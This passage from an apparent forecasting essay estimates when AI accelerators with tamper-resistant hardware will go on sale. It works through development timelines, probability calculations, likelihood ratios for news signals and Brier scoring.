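| Stage | Without the speed-up | With it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing sensors, circuits and firmware | 12 months | 6 months | Simulations can check many designs |
| Verifying the design and finding flaws | 6 months | 3 months | AI can search code and circuits for errors |
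| Fabrication and packaging trials | 12 months | 12 months | Factories and bonding tests take physical time |
| Reliability and false-alarm tests | 6 months | 6 months | Devices have to run for months |
| Certification | 6 months | 6 months | Laboratories and agencies have queues |
| Total | 42 months | 33 months | |

Doubling the speed of the digital work saves only 9 months out of 42. Even if AI did that work instantly, 24 months would remain. AI can't make a chip age three years in a week, but it could save some time on the physical work, for example by finding a flaw that would otherwise have required another production run.

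Nine months would still matter for an early deadline. If a programme is already under way and every delay is nine months shorter, the chance of a sale by the end of 2029 rises from 33% to 58%. But six months is probably too little for certification, since IBM's 4770 seems to have waited at least 16 months. A realistic certification delay for a new kind of device could cancel the nine-month saving, so the range of two to five years can stay as it is.

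AI also helps attackers. O'Gara and colleagues note that newer attacks already use machine learning to extract secrets from a chip's power use and other side effects, even when the chip has established defences. The same tools could help an attacker study a design or plan where to drill.

The maker can use AI to find and fix flaws until the chip is fabricated. After that, attackers can use better AI to look for flaws in silicon that nobody can change. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that frequent new generations limit the damage, because attackers have to start again every two or three years. That protection weakens if AI shortens the search from years to months. Makers may then need thicker margins and more testing, which would use up some of the time that AI saved in design.

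### The adjusted forecast

For certified tamper response, the adjustments leave the yearly chance of a start at 25% and the delay at two to five years. They put the chance of an existing programme at one in three and the chance that a programme succeeds at 70%. The forecasts are then:

- By the end of 2029: 0.7 × (⅓ × 33% + ⅔ × 4%) = 10%
- By the end of 2032: 0.7 × (⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 50%) = 47%

The same approach works for the tested enclosure, which start-ups such as TamperSec are already trying to build. The forecast assumes that the existing companies have a combined 40% chance of success, with a first sale one to four years after January 2027. It also assumes that one later entrant has a 25% chance of starting each year and, once started, faces the same delay and has the same chance of success. Under these assumptions, the probability of a first sale is 31% by the end of 2029 and 55% by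 the end of 2032.

AMD has already decided to start on sensors in the package. Production could slip by 18 months from the first half of 2028 and still begin by the end of 2029. The probability that it will have begun seems to be about 90% by that date and 97% by the end of 2032. The main risks are cancellation and serious trouble bonding the dies.

| Milestone | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 |
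|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the package | 90% | 97% |
| Tested enclosure | 31% | 55% |
| Certified tamper response | 10% | 47% |

The 10% estimate is less sensitive to its inputs than it looks, because few combinations of plausible inputs raise it above 25%. The 47% estimate is much more sensitive. Reducing the yearly chance of a start to 10% would alone lower it to 34%.

### News that should change the forecast

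A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of news should change a forecast. It is the probability of the news if the product will arrive by the forecast date, divided by its probability if the product won't. The forecaster converts the forecast to odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts back to a probability. A 47% forecast for certified tamper response by the end of 2032 corresponds to odds of 0.89 to 1. News with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 2.66 to 1, or 73%.

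The ratios below are rough judgements, and each update starts from 47%.

| Signal | Ratio | New forecast for the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD announces a data-centre accelerator with tamper response and a delivery date | 10 | 90% |
| A module that includes a data-centre accelerator appears on NIST's list of modules in process | 5 | 82% |
| The Commerce Department requires tamper response for some exported accelerators | 3 | 73% |
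| A major maker includes invasive physical attacks in an accelerator's threat model | 3 | 73% |
| Investigators show that smugglers used extracted keys to fake GPU locations | 2 | 64% |
| An independent laboratory fails to defeat Versal TR's shield | 1.5 | 57% |
| Versal TR's production slips by more than a year | 0.7 | 38% |
| The Commerce Department concludes that location software is enough | 0.7 | 38% |
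| No maker has announced a programme by the end of 2028 | 0.5 | 31% |

Threat models are worth watching because they change before products do. If a vendor published a bulletin like AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* for a data-centre GPU and promised a fix, that would be much stronger evidence that a product is coming than a general statement that security is important.

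AMD is also preparing versions of its Versal Premium Gen 2 chips with up to 32 gigabytes of memory inside the package, according to HotHardware's *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X*. A version with a shield over both the memory and the computing die would justify a ratio of about 2.

Most political news justifies a smaller update to the forecast than its headlines suggest. The Senate Banking Committee expects testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, plans more public hearings on Nvidia after Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Hearings would probably take place whether or not a protected accelerator was on its way, so their likelihood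 ratio is close to 1. A bill that specified seals, sensors or key erasure would justify a larger update.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same news twice. If the Commerce Department requires tamper response and Nvidia announces a compliant GPU a month later, the second event follows largely from the first. Multiplying the ratios of 3 and 10 would raise the forecast to 96%, which understates the risk of delays in production and certification. Using only the larger ratio is a simple way to avoid this.

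### Scoring the result

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast that an accelerator with certified tamper response will be on sale by the end of 2029 would score 0.01 if none were on sale by then and 0.81 if one were. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

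One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. It is better to record a probability for each milestone at the end of every year until 2032, update it when news arrives, and average the scores. The forecaster should also keep the old probabilities and the reasons for each change.

Earlier checkpoints can show which input was wrong. A one-in-three chance of an existing programme and a 25% yearly chance of a new one imply a 62% chance that at least one maker will have started by the end of 2028. If there is no trace of a programme by then, the start probabilities were probably too high. If a maker announces one in 2027 but certification continues past 2032, the estimated delay was too short. Todd identified two mistakes in forecasts from early 2025, corrected them by the end of that year, and made more accurate forecasts afterwards.
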